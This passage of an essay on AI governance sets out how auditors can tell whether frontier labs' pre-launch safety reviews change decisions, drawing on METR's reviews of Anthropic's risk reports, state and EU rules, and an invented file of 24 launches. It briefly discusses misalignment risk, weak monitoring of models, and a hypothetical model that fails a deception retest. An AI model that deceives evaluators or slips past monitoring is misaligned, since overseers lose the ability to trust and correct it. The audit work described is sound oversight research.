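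Managers can easily game this test by agreeing privately to launch, then waiting for the results before they hold a formal vote. The dates will be in the right order, but messages to the sales team may reveal that the decision came earlier. The right order is therefore weak evidence of deliberation, although a vote held before the results is strong evidence against it.

An auditor can learn more from drafts by comparing the version the reviewers received with the one the company released and tracing each change to a comment. A change is evidence of deliberation if the comment came first, the team had not already planned the change, and it affected the product or who could use it.

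METR has compared versions of Anthropic's risk reports in a similar way. In March, METR (2026) published two reviews of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, one of the 11 February version and one of the 3 March revision. In May, METR (2026) did the same for a report on whether Anthropic's models could automate research. Its first review found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

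METR kept both reviews, so outsiders can see what it objected to before Anthropic made any corrections. But Anthropic corrected documents about a model that was already on sale, so the corrections are not evidence that a review changed the launch.

A team can game a comparison of drafts by leaving an obvious mistake for the reviewers to find. The comparison may also miss a real effect if a reviewer informally suggests a repair before anyone has saved a first draft. To deal with both problems, the auditor should ask the engineers when they decided on each repair and check their answers against dated work plans.

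### Conditions, objections and withdrawals

For each condition, the auditor needs dated proof that the team met it before launch, preferably from someone outside the team. A ticket that the product manager marked "done" is not enough. The company may also have evaded the condition by softening its wording after a bad result, letting an executive waive it, or calling the launch a "preview" so that it did not yet apply. The auditor can detect softened wording by comparing the first version with the last, and can usually detect a mislabelled launch from the release date.

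Before the decision, an objection should get a written answer that addresses it specifically. If a reviewer writes that testers had only two days to attack a filter, the team could reply that it gave them ten more days and they found nothing new. It could also reject the objection by explaining that two days was enough because the filter is the same one it tested in March. A general statement such as "we take security seriously" would not address the objection.

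Managers who know about this test may ask reviewers to raise their concerns by phone. Reviewers may also record trivial objections to look diligent. The auditor should therefore interview reviewers in confidence, including some who have left, and compare their accounts with the minutes. The company has to protect the people who talk. A promise of protection may not be enough for staff at OpenAI, which dismissed the employee who had been METR's technical contact.

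Withdrawn proposals are the easiest to leave out of the review body's own list, so the auditor should not rely on it. Budgets, product code names and records of large training runs will show which projects existed. If a project had a launch date but no review file, the team either dropped it or bypassed the review.

The reasons in the log also need dates, because a team could later relabel a commercial cancellation as a safety decision.

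### Planting a flaw

Those tests reconstruct how reviewers handled the files they happened to receive. In a seeded test, an auditor submits a deliberately flawed file to see what they do, as the US government did when it submitted a fake surgical gel to three ethics boards.

The flaw must be serious and something a careful reader could find in the file. Suppose a safeguards report states that a filter blocked 98% of dangerous requests, but the attached log shows the testers used an older model. A reviewer who reads only the summary will miss this, but one who opens the log should stop the launch until someone repeats the test.

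An auditor could test reviewers by altering one document in a real launch file, with the consent of the board's chair, and revealing the change before anyone makes a decision. The auditor could also remove the names and dates from an old file with a known flaw and give it to reviewers who have never seen it. An entirely invented launch wouldn't fool anyone at a company with a few major models, because everyone there knows which ones exist.

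A small test limits what an auditor can conclude when reviewers catch every planted flaw. If they catch five out of five, their true catch rate could still be as low as 55%, because reviewers with that rate would catch all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). If they catch ten out of ten, the rate could still be as low as 74%. A single miss is more informative if the flaw was glaring, because it shows that a file with such a flaw can pass review.

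The company can spoil the test by warning reviewers, who will then read more carefully for a month, so the auditor should choose the date and tell as few people as possible. If the auditor reveals the flaw before the decision, the test can't show whether the company's leaders would have listened to the reviewers who found it.

### An invented file of 24 launches

Suppose a company gives an auditor its complete record for three years.

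| Outcome | Launches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approved unchanged | 15 | 63% |
| Approved with conditions | 7 | 29% |
| Delayed | 1 | 4% |
| Withdrawn | 1 | 4% |

The 29% is exact for those three years. It is a very rough estimate of how often this review body attaches conditions in the long run, with a 95% range from about 13% to 51%. The auditor could also leave out the withdrawn launch, since nobody decided on it, which would raise the share to 30%.

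With only seven conditions, the auditor can check them all. The table gives two sets of findings that would both fit the company's figures.

| Condition | First set of findings | Second set of findings |
|---|---|---|
| Block requests to write malware | The reviewers proposed the filter, and the team built it before launch | The filter was in the team's plan six weeks before the review |
| Sell only to verified businesses for 60 days | The sales team had planned a general launch | The sales team had already planned this because servers were short |
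| Retest the final version for deception | The model failed, and engineers retrained it | The test finished four days after launch, and the model passed |
| Make an AI agent ask before sending e-mails | The team added the step, although customers disliked it | The company's lawyers had already demanded the step |
| Have an outside laboratory attack the filter | The laboratory found a gap, and the team closed it before launch | An executive waived the condition |
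| Describe a known weakness in the system card | The team added a paragraph | The team added a paragraph |
| Watch for misuse after launch | The team did this for every product | The team did this for every product |

In the first set, five of the seven conditions changed a product or who could buy it. The reviewers therefore changed at least 21% of the 24 launches, which gives the auditor good reason to believe that they deliberate. In the second set, no condition changed more than a paragraph of text. The company could truthfully publish the same 29% in both cases.

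The delayed launch could also be evidence of either deliberation or rubber-stamping, depending on whether something other than the review, such as a server shortage, would have delayed it anyway.

Even the second set does not prove rubber-stamping. The auditor has shown that the conditions were empty, but has not yet looked at the 15 launches that the body approved unchanged. If the drafts show that the team removed a dangerous feature from five of those launches because it expected the reviewers to object, then the review changed as many launches as in the first set, through anticipatory compliance rather than conditions. If the drafts show no such changes and the reviewers also miss an obvious planted flaw, rubber-stamping becomes the best explanation.

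An audit would probably find some evidence of deliberation and some of rubber-stamping. An auditor who found three binding conditions and four empty ones should publish all seven, with the reasons for classifying each, because a single grade would not show how close the judgment was.

### Ranking the evidence

Most of the public evidence about AI launches comes from the companies, so an auditor has to decide how far to trust each kind. From weakest to strongest:

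1. A company's announcement after the event. The company picks the case and the reason after it knows how the decision turned out.
2. A detailed company document, such as a system card. Specific figures can turn out to be wrong, which gives the company a reason to be careful, but it still chooses what to leave out.
3. A record from the time of the decision, such as a dated test log or an e-mail objecting to a launch. Its author did not yet know whether the model would succeed or cause a scandal.
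4. A record that an independent person has checked against other evidence, for example by comparing the minutes with the test logs and interviewing the people who were there.

Sworn testimony, such as Kolter's about the two delays his committee requested, belongs between the second and third, because a witness risks punishment for lying but may remember events in a flattering way.

A record that ranks high for reliability may still be incomplete. The minutes of Coast IRB, the board that approved the fake gel, left out an objection its members had raised. An independent check can also be incomplete if the company decides which files the checker sees.

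### What developers must record or disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The law requires developers to review their published safety frameworks at least once a year, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They must also publish a transparency report by the time they launch a new model.

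*SB 53* requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they consider risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. An auditor can therefore learn the official procedure and whether the company changed it just before a launch. The law does not require the company to publish its minutes or votes, or to disclose whether a reviewer objected. It also extends whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, which may help reviewers whose objections were left out of the minutes.

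New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in amended form on 1 January 2027 and gives the state's financial regulator broad powers to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers will have to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

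The original version of New York's RAISE Act would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, but legislators dropped this requirement, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Under the final version, a developer that redacts its transparency report must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. An investigator could recover the redacted text, but not drafts or minutes that were never part of the report.

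The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a record of the decision itself. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. In it, they must justify their view that the risk is acceptable and describe how they decided to go ahead, including whether outside experts influenced the decision. They also agree to keep records of key safety decisions for at least ten years.

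The code is voluntary, however, and most of this material goes to the regulator rather than the public. A developer could describe its decision process accurately without mentioning that the process changed nothing. The AI Office would need to see the drafts to find that out.

Companies also have some control over which of their promises the law covers. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework that is weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy and has no binding rules on internal use. Dario Amodei defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility. An auditor should therefore ask which document the company treats as legally binding before checking whether it followed the rules.

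### What METR learned from withheld material

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 is a rare case in which outsiders read both the public version and a fuller internal one. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after cybersecurity incidents involving its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It also revealed that its staff were heavily using an unreleased model more capable than any it sold. The *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on how the company reviews models before internal use.

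Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

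The withheld material included examples that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An auditor who read only the public report could have reached the same conclusion about the overall risk but trusted the monitoring too much. Monitoring is one of the main safeguards, and one of the conditions that developers most often cite when they release a model.

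METR was not confident that the methods in the report would have detected a higher risk. If not, Anthropic would have reported "low" even if the risk had been higher. Jurkovic and colleagues also relied entirely on the internal report, so they could not check its claims against test logs or interview the staff who made the decisions. They judged whether the risk was low, not whether a review had changed any release.

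Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed only minor points after hearing the company's comments, which is reassuring about this review. But if Anthropic had vetoed it, the public might never have learned that it existed, so published reviews are not a fair sample of what evaluators conclude.

### More access, less published evidence

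METR had much better access for its next assessment. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but it thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold for speeding up AI research. In August, Anthropic had said that its models had not met its threshold for such acceleration, though it was less confident about this.

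The finding is useful because a threshold is only a constraint if someone notices when a model crosses it. But outsiders can't easily check the finding. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

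This reason is plausible, since details of how a company speeds up its own research would be valuable to rivals. METR could say when redactions affected its conclusions, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR said had several plausible interpretations.

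In October, METR saw relatively little and Anthropic redacted nothing. In November, METR saw far more but could publish only a minority of what mattered most. An auditor of launch reviews would probably face the same trade-off between access and publication, although the tests above require less confidential information. A competitor would gain little from knowing the dates of a test, an objection and a vote, even if the test's contents had to stay confidential.

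### Proposals for stronger audits

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by Miles Brundage, proposed a general auditing scheme in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Outside auditors would verify companies' safety and security claims using secure access to non-public information. The scheme has four assurance levels, ranging from a time-limited examination of an AI system to continuous checks on the company, using methods meant to work even if it tries to deceive the auditors.

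The levels matter for launch reviews because an auditor on a short visit can compare dates and drafts but can't rule out a second, hidden set of messages. If an audit report named its level, readers would at least know which kinds of cheating the auditor could have missed.

Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, doubts that auditors can yet verify companies' safety claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that the claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. She wants evaluators to publish as much evidence as they can, partly so that other scientists can judge how good the evaluators are.

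Her objection applies more to audits of risk than to audits of decisions. An auditor can find out whether leaders approved a model before the tests were finished without knowing how dangerous the model is. But without some agreement about the science, the auditor can't always tell whether a reviewer's objection should have succeeded.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Gyges also questions METR's independence, citing its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to refuse the job.

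METR has nevertheless criticized Anthropic's evidence three times this year, in May, October and November, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. Each time, though, it agreed with the company that the risk was low or very low. It would be a harder test of METR's independence if it concluded just before a launch that the risk was too high, because Anthropic could ignore the finding or end METR's access.

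Government auditors with a legal right to the files would be harder to dismiss, but they would need staff who understand the tests. Until such auditors exist, a developer could make outside checks easier by depositing dated copies of each submission, test plan and launch schedule with a third party before the review begins. An auditor could then compare the originals with what the company released, even a year later.
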